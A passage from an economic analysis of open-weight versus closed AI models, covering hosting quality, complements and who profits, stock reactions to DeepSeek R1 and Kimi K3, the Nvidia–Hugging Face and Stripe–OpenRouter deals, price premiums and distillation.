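The response is weak partly because hosts sell different services built on the same weights. Demirer and colleagues compared each host's speed with that of the slowest host of the same model, and in about one case in seven the host was more than five times as fast. Faster hosts tended to charge more.

Hosts can also change the model itself, by limiting how much text it accepts at once or by storing each weight with fewer digits. Using fewer digits, called lowering the precision, saves memory and computing but can make the answers worse. Customers can easily measure speed, but they may not notice slightly worse answers for weeks.

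Wheat can trade as a commodity because inspectors grade it, so buyers know what they will get from a given grade. A model's name doesn't guarantee that two hosts will give equally good answers. A careful customer has to test each host, which makes switching more expensive, and a low price may reflect a poorer version. The easiest remedy is to test a few hosts and set the router to use only those. The customer still has more choice than with most closed models, but fewer hosts compete for their business.

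### Running, adapting and keeping a model

Supporters of open weights value privacy and offline use as well as low prices. A hospital can run a model on its own machines, so patients' records never leave the building. Some models can work without an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the phone.

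A company can also adapt an open-weight model to its own work, using LoRA or more extensive retraining, and keep the result. Developers of closed models may offer adaptation as a service, but the adapted model stays on machines the developer controls or licenses.

The third advantage is that customers can keep using an old version. DeepSeek replaced the April version of V4 Pro in August, but twelve hosts were still selling the old one in mid-November, some for as little as $1.50 per million output tokens, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423*. A company that had built and tested its software on that version did not have to redo the work. Users of closed models don't have this option. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT's consumer users in August 2025, Willison called it a "surprise deprecation". Hosts may also drop an old open model once few people want it, but a customer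 can save a copy of the weights and run it elsewhere.

These freedoms take staff and money to use. In the survey behind Mozilla's report, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models, according to Mozilla's summary. Asked what made open models difficult, 27% named the cost of machines, 26% security, privacy or legal compliance, and 24% maintenance. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla concludes that open models need better tools. For now, a company that runs its own model pays for engineers as well as computing, while a closed developer's price already includes much of the engineering work.

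### When the model is too big to run yourself

Kimi K3 is a hard case for this argument. Serving it takes at least eight machines with eight processors each, according to NeuronFeed's account of Mozilla's report. If each processor rents for $3 an hour, all 64 cost about $138,000 a month. Moonshot's launch price was $15 per million output tokens. Ignoring charges for input, a company would have to generate more than nine billion tokens a month before renting the processors became cheaper than paying Moonshot.

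Almost everyone else needs a host, and Moonshot's licence requires large hosts to reach an agreement with it first. Interconnected calls the $20 million revenue threshold "comically low", because nearly every cloud company that resells models is above it. If Moonshot charges these hosts a fee, the price can fall only to the cost of computing plus that fee.

K3 was also expensive for an open model. Taboga found that running it through the Artificial Analysis tests cost 3.8 times as much as running xAI's Grok 4.5, a closed model that scored slightly lower.

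Even so, more hosts joined the first seven, most of which had matched Moonshot's price. OpenRouter later listed 21, with output prices ranging from $9.60 to $18. Moonshot's newer model, K3.1 Pro, costs $10, which may explain part of the fall in price. Extra hosts also help when a developer runs short of machines. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions soon after K3's launch, but once the weights were out, customers could buy access to the model elsewhere.

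### How much work needs the best model?

Supporters also reply that few customers need a model as large as K3. Mozilla estimates that the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the overall leader, and the best for a single processor 23 points below. These smaller models may be good enough for summarising documents, extracting data or answering routine customer questions. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), one investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, leaving perhaps 5% for OpenAI and Anthropic.

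Closed developers already seem to be under pressure to lower their prices. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%. Anthropic was advertising Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. The two companies also compete with each other, so open models are not the only reason for the lower prices.

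The investor's forecast could come true without ruining either company. If the hardest 5% of requests each cost 20 times as much as the others, they would account for just over half of all spending. Open models could then turn most AI work into a commodity while closed developers kept the part that pays best.

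## The case that profits go to the owners of chips, clouds and distribution

Closed developers and hosts of open models both need chips, data centres and a way to reach customers, which they may not own. Supporters of a third view expect the owners of these things to take most of the profit, whichever models people use. If they are right, publishing weights would hurt companies that sell models and help those that sell what models need.

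Economists call a product a complement if it makes another product more useful, as petrol does for a car. An AI model's complements include chips, cloud hosting, the harness, and any app or marketplace that customers already use.

### Who profits from an invention

The economist David Teece explained in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) why inventors often lose out to imitators. One of his examples was the CT scanner, which the British company EMI brought to the American market in 1973. The machine was complicated, so hospitals also needed training and servicing, which General Electric was much better placed to supply. By 1981, EMI had left the business.

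An inventor with a strong patent or a well-kept secret has time to buy or rent the other assets and services needed to sell the product. But Teece argued that when a product is easy to copy, who profits depends on who owns these complements. Owners of generic complements, such as ordinary lorries, have to compete for work, while owners of specialised ones, such as a network of engineers who can repair scanners, can demand a large share of the profit.

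A developer that publishes its model's weights makes the model very easy to copy. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 retains some protection by requiring large hosts to reach an agreement with the company first. DeepSeek's licence for R1 has no such condition, so anyone with enough chips could sell access to R1 without paying DeepSeek. The chip owners' earnings would then depend on how scarce chips are.

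### Making a complement cheap

A company can also push down the price of a complement on purpose, a strategy the programmer Joel Spolsky described in his 2002 essay *Strategy Letter V*. People buy more of a product when the things they use with it get cheaper, so a company gains if it can turn those things into commodities. Spolsky thought IBM was paying programmers to improve free software because it earned its money from consulting.

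Suppose an AI task requires $2 of computing from a cloud company and a model whose developer charges $8 per task. At a total price of $10, customers buy a million tasks, and the cloud company takes in $2 million. Then another developer releases an equally good model for free. The total price falls to $2, customers buy four million tasks, and the cloud company takes in $8 million without raising its price.

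If no other company had machines to rent, the cloud company could earn even more. Customers were willing to pay $10 for each of the first million tasks, so it could charge that much for computing alone and take in $10 million. If many companies had machines, competition would hold the price near $2 and customers would keep the saving. Owners of complements can therefore count on high profits from free models only if they face little competition themselves.

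### Old companies and new models

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj applied Teece's theory to AI in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024). They expected a few large companies to dominate the industry because those companies controlled the complements that newcomers would need. Newcomers might produce good models but would end up in subordinate roles. Azoulay and his colleagues thought governments could counter this by helping companies share access to complements, and they also saw some hope in a "rogue" technology giant that supported open models to weaken other giants.

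David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker were more critical of openness itself. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), they accepted that open models can be easier to inspect, reuse and extend. But they argued that openness does little to spread power when a handful of companies own the computing needed to build and run large models. It may even strengthen those companies. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, both free software that developers use to build models. When outsiders adopt a company's tools, they improve them without pay, learn the company's way of working and produce things the company can easily add to its own products.

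Newcomers have since done better than one might expect from these arguments. DeepSeek and Moonshot built models nearly as good as the best closed ones, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, now earns more revenue than OpenAI. But Anthropic makes nearly half its sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it spent more than half its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026.

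The cloud companies also partly own some of their customers. Taboga notes that Amazon holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Alphabet in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. These companies can earn money from hosting both open and closed models and from the rising value of the closed developers. Anthropic's 85% gross margin still counts against the strongest form of the third view, because Anthropic would not have so much left after serving its customers if the owners of computing could take nearly all the profit.

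### What investors expected

Share prices are another way to see who stands to lose from a strong open model. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, used an event study to compare market reactions to two Chinese releases, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. An event study measures how prices change over a few days around a piece of news, assuming that investors quickly act on what they learn.

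DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after people had seen early usage figures and outside analyses. Prices reacted almost immediately to K3, released on 16 July, so Taboga used 15 to 17 July. Each change is measured from the close of trading on the first day to the close on the last, so the R1 figures cover one day of trading, because of a weekend, and the K3 figures cover two.

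| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |

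The two broad US indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies took the heaviest losses. Taboga attributes this difference to what investors learned from each release. DeepSeek appeared to have trained a leading model very cheaply, which suggested that developers would need fewer chips. Moonshot did not claim to have trained its model cheaply, and its prices were closer to those of other top models. Investors learned in July that another company could sell a model of that quality.

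Zhipu and MiniMax were the most exposed because they sold similar models and had few other sources of income. Zhipu had the highest-scoring open model until K3 appeared. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open models, but they can earn money from any good model through their clouds, popular apps and long-standing customers.

Taboga warns against treating the figures as the effect of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods. In July, investors were also reassessing chip companies in general, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Other news could have made the falls larger or smaller, so the figures don't set an upper limit on the releases' effect. The choice of dates also depended partly on judgement.

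Bad news about chips or the war would probably not have cut Zhipu's value by a third while leaving Alibaba's almost unchanged. K3 is a more likely cause. But the difference doesn't prove that Alibaba's other businesses protected its AI business, because Alibaba's shares would also have barely moved if AI models were only a small part of its value. If they made up a twentieth of that value and also lost 35%, the shares would fall by only 1.75%.

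Taboga found a similar pattern among American developers, though with weaker data. Contracts that let people bet on the future share prices of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 1.8% and 5.0% after K3's release. Both companies were still private, and the contracts traded on cryptocurrency exchanges that may have had few buyers and sellers.

### Why cheap models can hurt a chip company

Nvidia's 17% fall seems to contradict the theory, since a cheaper model should help the company that sells the chips it runs on. But R1 was more efficient as well as cheaper. For a given kind of chip,

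chips needed = tokens produced × chips needed per token

If a new model needs a tenth as many chips per token, chip sales rise only if people use more than ten times as many tokens. That saving comes from making the model more efficient, since publishing its weights doesn't change how many chips it needs. Investors in January 2025 seem to have doubted that usage would grow enough to make up for greater efficiency.

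Chip sales then kept growing. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion a year later. The 2026 figure was more than four times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the second quarter of that year. Taboga calls this growth an example of the Jevons paradox, in which total use of a resource rises after people learn to use it more efficiently.

Lower prices aside, demand for chips also rose because reasoning models and agents use far more tokens on each task than earlier chatbots did, and because developers were buying chips to train new models. Nvidia's revenue therefore shows that cheap models did not reduce demand for chips, but it does not show that they caused the growth.

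### When Moonshot ran out of machines

A company with a good model also needs enough computing power to serve it. Demand for K3 was so high that within days of its launch Moonshot ran short of computing power and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared, producing 33 tokens a second against 73 for Claude Fable 5. K3's size may partly explain its slowness.

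Once the weights were public, other hosts could serve the customers Moonshot had attracted, so the shortage cost it revenue. Its licence might still bring it a share of what those customers pay other hosts. Teece describes a similar case in EMI, which created demand for its invention but was less well equipped than other companies to meet it.

Investors had not given up on Moonshot, though. Taboga cites reports that it was seeking to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, roughly a hundred times its annual revenue. Investors presumably expected it to get more machines and earn a good deal from its models.

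Besides computing, Taboga's list of what weights leave out includes search systems that give the model current information and a company willing to sign a contract. A bank or hospital may need a supplier that promises to handle data in a certain way and accepts liability if something goes wrong. A downloaded file comes with neither commitment. A host can provide both and charge for them, even if it has no control over the model.

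### What happened with Linux

Something similar happened with free software. Linux is an operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, and anyone may use or change it for free. In the 1990s, companies that sold software saw Linux and other free programs as a threat. Thirty years later, free and paid software are both widely used. Taboga gives several reasons for this, all of which could apply to AI.

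Free software appealed most to organisations that wanted to inspect or change it and had the engineers to do so. Many others preferred to pay for a finished system with support. Sellers of paid software also added services such as security and managed databases, which were harder to replace than the software itself. Free web-server software made websites cheaper to build, which increased demand for the paid products they needed.

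Some companies learned to earn money directly from free software. Microsoft, once hostile to Linux, now rents out machines that run it. Amazon built a cloud business partly on free programs that others had written. Red Hat gave customers a tested version of Linux and charged for support, and IBM bought the company for $34 billion in 2019.

Google's use of Linux supports Widder, West and Whittaker's concern about entrenchment. Google built its Android phone system on Linux and made the basic system free for phone makers. But makers also wanted Google's app store, and to get it they had to install Google's search app and browser too. This kept Google in control of the way many people reached the internet. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for this requirement.

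The comparison with AI has limits. Taboga points out that companies spend large sums training open-weight models and publish them for strategic reasons, whereas volunteers did much of the early work on free software. A programmer can fix one fault in Linux and share the repair with everyone, but one organisation usually has to pay for an expensive training run to produce a new generation of a large model. That makes the cost harder to spread among everyone who benefits.

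Linux costs almost nothing extra to run on a computer someone already owns, but a large AI model needs expensive chips for every answer, so chip owners may have more power over open models than computer makers had over Linux. Not every software company survived the spread of Linux. Sun Microsystems, which sold its own operating system and machines, lost business to cheaper Linux servers, and Oracle bought it in 2010.

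### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

In 2026, two companies that earn money from complements to AI models agreed to buy important channels for distributing those models. In the larger deal, Nvidia agreed on 3 September to pay about $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download open models. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and holds over 3 million models.

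Nusca (2026), in *Nvidia buys Hugging Face, OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Astra*, links the acquisition to chip development by Nvidia's largest customers. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are developing their own chips so they can buy fewer from Nvidia. Most companies that run open models are too small to design a chip. If more AI work moves to these smaller companies, Nvidia depends less on its largest customers, so it has a good reason to help open models spread.

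Under the new agreement, Nvidia will own all of Hugging Face. In 2025, Hugging Face reportedly turned down a $500 million investment because it would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer, that users could choose their own clouds and chips, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's machines to build on the site or deploy a model through it. Artificial Studio (2026), a software company's blog, reports that Nvidia also told the US securities regulator it had committed to keeping the platform open, which would make the promise harder to abandon quietly.

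But Nvidia could favour its own products without making them compulsory, by preparing new models for its own chips first or making those chips the default. Huang did not address either possibility in his announcement. For now Nvidia has little to gain from driving away users of rival chips, because it dominates the market and almost any growth in open models brings it business. It would have more reason to favour its own chips if its rivals became stronger.

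The US Justice Department is looking into this risk. Officials are asking whether the Hugging Face deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). They are also examining Nvidia's wider conduct in an investigation that began under President Biden. According to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and its processors from Groq, a chip start-up. If Nvidia did this, it would be a clear case of using one scarce product to sell others, but an investigation is not proof that it did.

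As of 4 December, Nvidia still needed regulators' approval to buy Hugging Face and expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). About $11.9 billion of the price would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees who stay.

### Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, agreed in August to buy OpenRouter. It completed the purchase in November (Stripe Japan, *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了*, 2026). The companies did not disclose the price in August. *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) lists press reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion. Bloomberg had earlier reported a figure above $7 billion.

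Even the lowest of these is more than five times the $1.3 billion at which investors valued OpenRouter in May. *Stripe reportedly acquires OpenRouter, the AI model router, for over $7bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) argues that Stripe was paying for OpenRouter's position between customers and models. As models multiply and become more alike, someone still has to route requests to them and bill customers.

OpenRouter (2026) was handling more than 10 trillion tokens a day in August. If customers paid an average of 60 cents per million tokens, they would spend about $2.2 billion a year, and a 5.5% fee on all of that would bring in about $120 million. A price of $7 billion would be nearly 60 times that annual fee income, so Stripe must expect far more traffic or some other way to earn money from it.

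Profits could go to whoever handles billing. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* points out that Stripe already handles payments for companies that sell AI models, and that in January it bought Metronome, which measures and bills for usage. With OpenRouter, Stripe also serves the companies that buy those models. Albergotti's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026) suggests that routing may become a commodity, and that this may be the purpose of the acquisition. By Spolsky's logic, Stripe could make routing very cheap and profit from the payments around it.

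OpenRouter promised that its commitment to treating models equally "doesn't bend to any model, any provider, or any parent company", and that it would keep choosing models and hosts according to what was best for the user. Stripe does not sell a leading model of its own, so it has less reason than OpenAI or Google would to steer customers to a particular one. But many of the companies competing for OpenRouter's traffic also pay Stripe for other services, and customers may not notice small changes in how the router ranks those companies.

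Customers can choose the host for each request or buy from a host directly. That limits what Stripe could gain by favouring certain sellers. It also limits what Stripe can charge for routing, so OpenRouter is a less secure source of profit than a supply of scarce chips.

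## Why buyers pay several times more for closed models

In the summer of 2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million input tokens and open ones $0.23, yet customers sent most of their work to the closed models. They may have gotten better results, trusted the suppliers more, or found switching too much trouble. How long the premium can last depends on the reason. A premium for quality lasts as long as closed models stay better, and one for trust could last longer. A premium from lock-in weakens as customers start new projects, because they have nothing to rebuild if they choose an open model.

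Nagle and Yue calculated these averages from daily prices and usage, giving popular models more weight and using the lowest price any host offered. Over their whole period, May to September 2025, open models cost about 16% as much as closed ones. That makes closed models about six times as expensive, while the summer averages imply eight times. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and brought in about 96% of the revenue.

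The difference in test scores was much smaller than the difference in price. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the open models people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones. Nagle and Yue also measured how long open models took to match each week's best closed model. On GPQA, the average time fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. Across their tests, open models usually caught up within three to six months.

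Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed models with the same price and scores. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they let price and scores affect open and closed models differently, so its size is uncertain.

### Customers who paid more for a lower score

Someone who buys an expensive model with a high score may be paying for quality. Nagle and Yue therefore looked for customers who used a closed model when an open one was cheaper and higher-scoring. They call such a closed model "dominated".

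GPT-4.1, for example, got far more use than Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B, despite its higher price and lower test scores. GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million input tokens and scored 67% on GPQA and 46% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Qwen 235B cost $0.18 and scored 75% and 52%.

Nagle and Yue repeated this comparison for every closed model each week from June to August, on each of four benchmarks. On average, 92% of closed models were dominated, and these accounted for 79% of closed models' tokens. The researchers then recalculated the bill as if all those tokens had gone to better-scoring open models. Where several open models qualified, they tried the highest-scoring, the cheapest and the one with the best ratio of score to price. On average, prices would have fallen by 71% and scores would have risen by 14%.

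The test favors open models in two ways. An open model that beat Claude at science questions counted as better even if it was worse at programming. The calculation also assumes that the replacement would use the same number of tokens, although some open models use many more than their closed competitors.

Some of the saving didn't require an open model, because, as Nagle and Yue point out, newer closed models were also better and cheaper than some of the closed models people were using. Trust in closed suppliers can't explain why a customer would keep paying for an old closed model when a better one costs less. More likely, the customer hadn't noticed the new model or hadn't found time to test it.

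They also ran the exercise in reverse, moving users of open models to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well. This would have raised total spending on OpenRouter by 1.0% to 3.5%. Because open models brought in about 4% of revenue, their users would have paid roughly 25% to 85% more, rather than six times as much. Closed developers also sold cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. Much of the premium was therefore a price gap between the most popular closed models and the cheapest adequate models, whether open or closed.

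### How $34 million became $24.8 billion

OpenRouter's customers spent about $49 million during the 14 weeks of the exercise. Nagle and Yue's estimates of the saving ranged from 57% to 80%, and their middle estimate of 70.6% comes to about $34 million. To apply that percentage to the whole market, they needed to know how much businesses spent on model APIs in 2025.

They started with a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. They took it to mean that businesses spent $3.5 billion in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Assuming that spending grew exponentially, they projected another $26.7 billion for the second half, or $35.1 billion for the year:

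$35.1 billion × 70.6% = $24.8 billion

More than three quarters of that market is a projection. If spending had grown in a straight line, the year's total would have been $21.2 billion and the saving about $15 billion. According to Demirer and colleagues, the same survey shows that spending rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. If those are annual rates, growth at a constant percentage would put the market at about $9.5 billion and the saving at less than $7 billion. Nagle and Yue's other methods, based on Google's token counts and OpenAI's API revenue, gave larger estimates of the market and savings of up to $48.3 billion.

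All these figures are based on the assumptions that other businesses choose models as OpenRouter's customers do and that hosts could take on the extra work without raising prices. They also leave out switching costs, as Nagle acknowledged of the $25 billion estimate in an interview with Eastwood (*AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*). He expects switching to be costly in the short run even where it saves money later. The estimate is therefore better understood as the value customers seemed to place on everything except price and test scores than as money they wasted.

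### The limits of OpenRouter's data

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles between 0.3% and 1.1% of the market. Demirer and colleagues describe its customers as mostly app developers, with a larger share of start-ups than the wider economy. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent tokens in their data. OpenRouter's data don't cover ChatGPT subscribers, companies that buy directly from Anthropic, or hospitals that run open models on their own machines.

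Nagle and Yue think their result is conservative because people who choose a service built for switching should be more willing than most to try open models. Businesses elsewhere may therefore use them even less. That is plausible for companies that buy from hosts, but the companies most enthusiastic about open models may run them privately, and nobody has a good count of that use.

Researchers disagree even about open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues put it at 25% in December 2025, using data they had to collect from OpenRouter's website. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about a third in late 2025, based on the company's internal records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors.

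Some customers also pay less than list price, because cached input is discounted. Aubakirova and colleagues included these discounts, counted input and output together, and found that Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1.94 per million tokens and DeepSeek V3 cost $0.39, so Claude was still about five times as expensive.

### Prices at equal scores

Demirer and colleagues compared the list prices of 152 models in December 2025, adjusting for each model's score on the Artificial Analysis index. Open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same score (roughly 90% in the paper's summary). The estimate ranged from 85% to 91% depending on which other features they adjusted for, such as how much text a model could accept.

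Adjusting for test scores therefore does little to narrow the price gap. But an average across models on sale can include some that few people buy, so the gap is compatible with the much smaller premium in Nagle and Yue's reverse exercise, where customers picked the cheapest closed model that met their needs.

People also used open and closed models for different work. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's tokens, while roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's. A mistake in a program can take a programmer hours to fix, but a dull line in a story does the reader little harm. A comparison of Claude's and DeepSeek's average prices is therefore partly a comparison of what people will pay for help with programming and what they will pay for entertainment.

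Demirer and colleagues also found large differences between kinds of work. The average model used for programming scored 0.51 on an index from 0 to 1, while the average model used for translation scored 0.32. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search-engine rankings and $0.17 for translation.

This supports the view that people pay for quality where they need it, but few were paying for the best models. About 90% of tokens went to models scoring 0.6 or less, while the top model scored above 0.7. Many customers were paying closed-model prices for mid-range closed models, which open models could match on the tests.

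### Why two studies disagree about price

If customers cared mostly about price, cheaper models would attract much more use. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of how sales respond to a host's price cut implies an elasticity of 1.11. Aubakirova and colleagues found an elasticity of only 0.05 to 0.07, which would mean that price hardly matters.

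The two studies compare different things. Aubakirova and colleagues plotted the usage of hundreds of models against their prices. Better models tend to cost more and attract more customers, which hides the effect of price. Suppose a strong model costs $10 and a weak one $1, and customers use them equally. The plot would show no relationship between price and use, even if customers would use the strong model much more at $5.

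Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing hosts that sold the same model. They also controlled for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in the model's popularity. When they ignored the differences between models, their own estimate fell to 0.55.

In a table in Nagle and Yue's appendix, their estimate of the effect of price also rose as they allowed for more differences in quality, which helps connect the two results.

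| What the researchers compared | Extra use with a 10% lower price |
|---|---|
| Different models, ignoring quality (Aubakirova and colleagues) | 0.5–0.7% |
| Different models, allowing for openness (Nagle and Yue) | about 6% |
| Different models, allowing for openness and six test scores (Nagle and Yue) | about 11% |
| The same open model at different hosts (Demirer and colleagues) | about 11% |

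Nagle and Yue's higher figure comes from only 82 models, and they warn that their estimates don't prove cause and effect. Demirer and colleagues' figure partly reflects OpenRouter's software, which often chooses the host for the customer.

Customers therefore respond to price more than the flat plot suggests. But none of these figures measures how many people would leave Claude if DeepSeek became cheaper. A customer who moves between two hosts of the same model keeps the same weights, so has much less to test than one who changes models.

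### How far behind open models are now

Nagle and Yue's data end in September 2025, but more recent estimates of the lag are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own index, compared with three months in an earlier estimate.

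The length of a lag does not show how much the leading model improved during it. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports equals 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Mozilla measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a person would need. It found that open models reached a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. In its September report, both kinds of model could handle tasks under eight hours and neither could reliably handle tasks over twelve, so the closed models' lead mattered mainly for tasks in between. That range moves upward as models improve, so if a company's tasks stay the same length, an open model will eventually be able to do them.

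The lag is longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where it is six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model to do well on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that open developers do this more than closed ones, and that public tests miss many of the improvements in the best closed models.

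### Why a small difference in scores can be worth a lot

Mozilla gives two examples of larger gaps. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. On a test of professional work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

Small differences in accuracy can also add up over a long task. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right will finish about 90% of such jobs, while one that gets 99% right will finish only 37%. A test of single steps would show almost no difference between them.

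Suppose the more accurate model costs $6 per job and the other $1, and that each failure takes $50 of staff time to fix. The expected cost per job is $10.76 with the expensive model and $32.70 with the cheap one. If fixing a failure costs only $5, the cheap model has the lower expected cost, at $4.17 against $6.48. Real agents can correct some of their own mistakes, which would narrow the gap, but two sensible customers could still look at the same scores and prices and choose differently.

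### Can rivals copy the lead?

A premium for quality would shrink if rivals could copy the best models as soon as they appeared. Distillation is the most direct way to try. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Taboga reports that Anthropic counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges.

Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said these focused on agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. The best results later reported for Kimi K3 were in the same areas. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data to train K3, and the accusations remain disputed.

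If the accusations are true, the data was cheap. Even if each of the 16 million exchanges had produced 5,000 tokens, the output would have cost about $2 million at Claude Opus 4.8's list price of $25 per million tokens. That is a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

But Taboga gives two reasons why copying may work less well than this suggests. The first is that a copy's mistakes build up. Suppose a student model has a small chance ε of departing from what its teacher would do at each step. Over a task of T steps,

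chance of at least one departure = 1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a student model has a 0.5% chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one is 5% over 10 steps but 63% over 200. A mistake puts the student in a situation the teacher's examples may never have covered. A model trained by reinforcement learning, which means trying tasks and getting rewards for good results, has practised in situations its own mistakes created. It has therefore had a chance to learn how to recover, which is hard to learn from a teacher that rarely needed to.

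The second reason is that closed developers can hide the output most useful for training another model. A student model would learn more from a reasoning model's intermediate working than from its final answers, so developers can withhold the working or show only a summary. They can also slow down accounts that seem to be collecting training data. Ordinary customers lose little from these measures.

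Neither reason rules out distillation as a first step. A developer can copy what it can and then use reinforcement learning on its own tasks, a method DeepSeek used extensively for R1. Moonshot's K3 also came second to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test built from long office projects. If Moonshot did copy Claude, copying did not stop K3 from doing well on long tasks. If Moonshot did not copy Claude, closed developers can lose much of their lead even when nobody copies them.

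Taboga also points out that distillation may raise a model's test scores without giving it the teacher's ability to recover from mistakes. That would affect Nagle and Yue's comparison, because a distilled model could beat a closed one on a benchmark and still do worse in daily use.

### Quality, trust or lock-in?

Quality is the best explanation for the premium on long, difficult work where failures are expensive. Claude's heavy use in programming fits this, as do the larger gaps on private tests. Quality is a less convincing explanation for why many customers used mid-range or outdated closed models when better models were available for less.

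How much trust matters to buyers is harder to judge from OpenRouter's data. Taboga notes that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence, and that an earlier version of Kimi disclosed a user's résumé to an unrelated person. A bank could reasonably refuse to send its data to Moonshot, but it could run Moonshot's weights on its own machines. Nagle told Eastwood that some companies wrongly believe even this would make their data public. A premium based on that mistake should fade as buyers learn more.

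OpenRouter's customers don't seem to have avoided Chinese models in particular. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open models handled an average of 13.0% of weekly tokens over the year to November 2025, and other open models 13.7%. Banks and hospitals, which are probably rare among OpenRouter's customers, might choose differently.

Lock-in was probably weaker on OpenRouter than elsewhere, because customers there can change models without opening a new account or building a new connection. They would still have to adjust their prompts and repeat their tests, which could explain why some kept using outdated models. Closed models' share of tokens fell sharply in 2026, but this is consistent with existing customers being locked in, because the fall came largely from new work going to open models.

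Better data could separate these explanations. Demirer and colleagues say the ideal study of substitution would randomize which users get access to a model. A company could also have its staff do the same work with open and closed models in the same harness, without telling them which was which. If staff still preferred the closed model and it saved enough of their time to cover its price, the company would be paying for quality. If the preference disappeared, reputation would be a better explanation.

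Researchers could measure lock-in by comparing new and existing customers who do similar work. If new customers chose open models much more often, switching costs would probably be holding existing customers back. Researchers could measure trust in the seller by comparing what customers pay for the same open weights from hosts that offer similar speed but different contracts. A bank that pays extra for a host that accepts liability is paying for the contract, since the model is the same.

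## Whether makers of open models can pay for the next one

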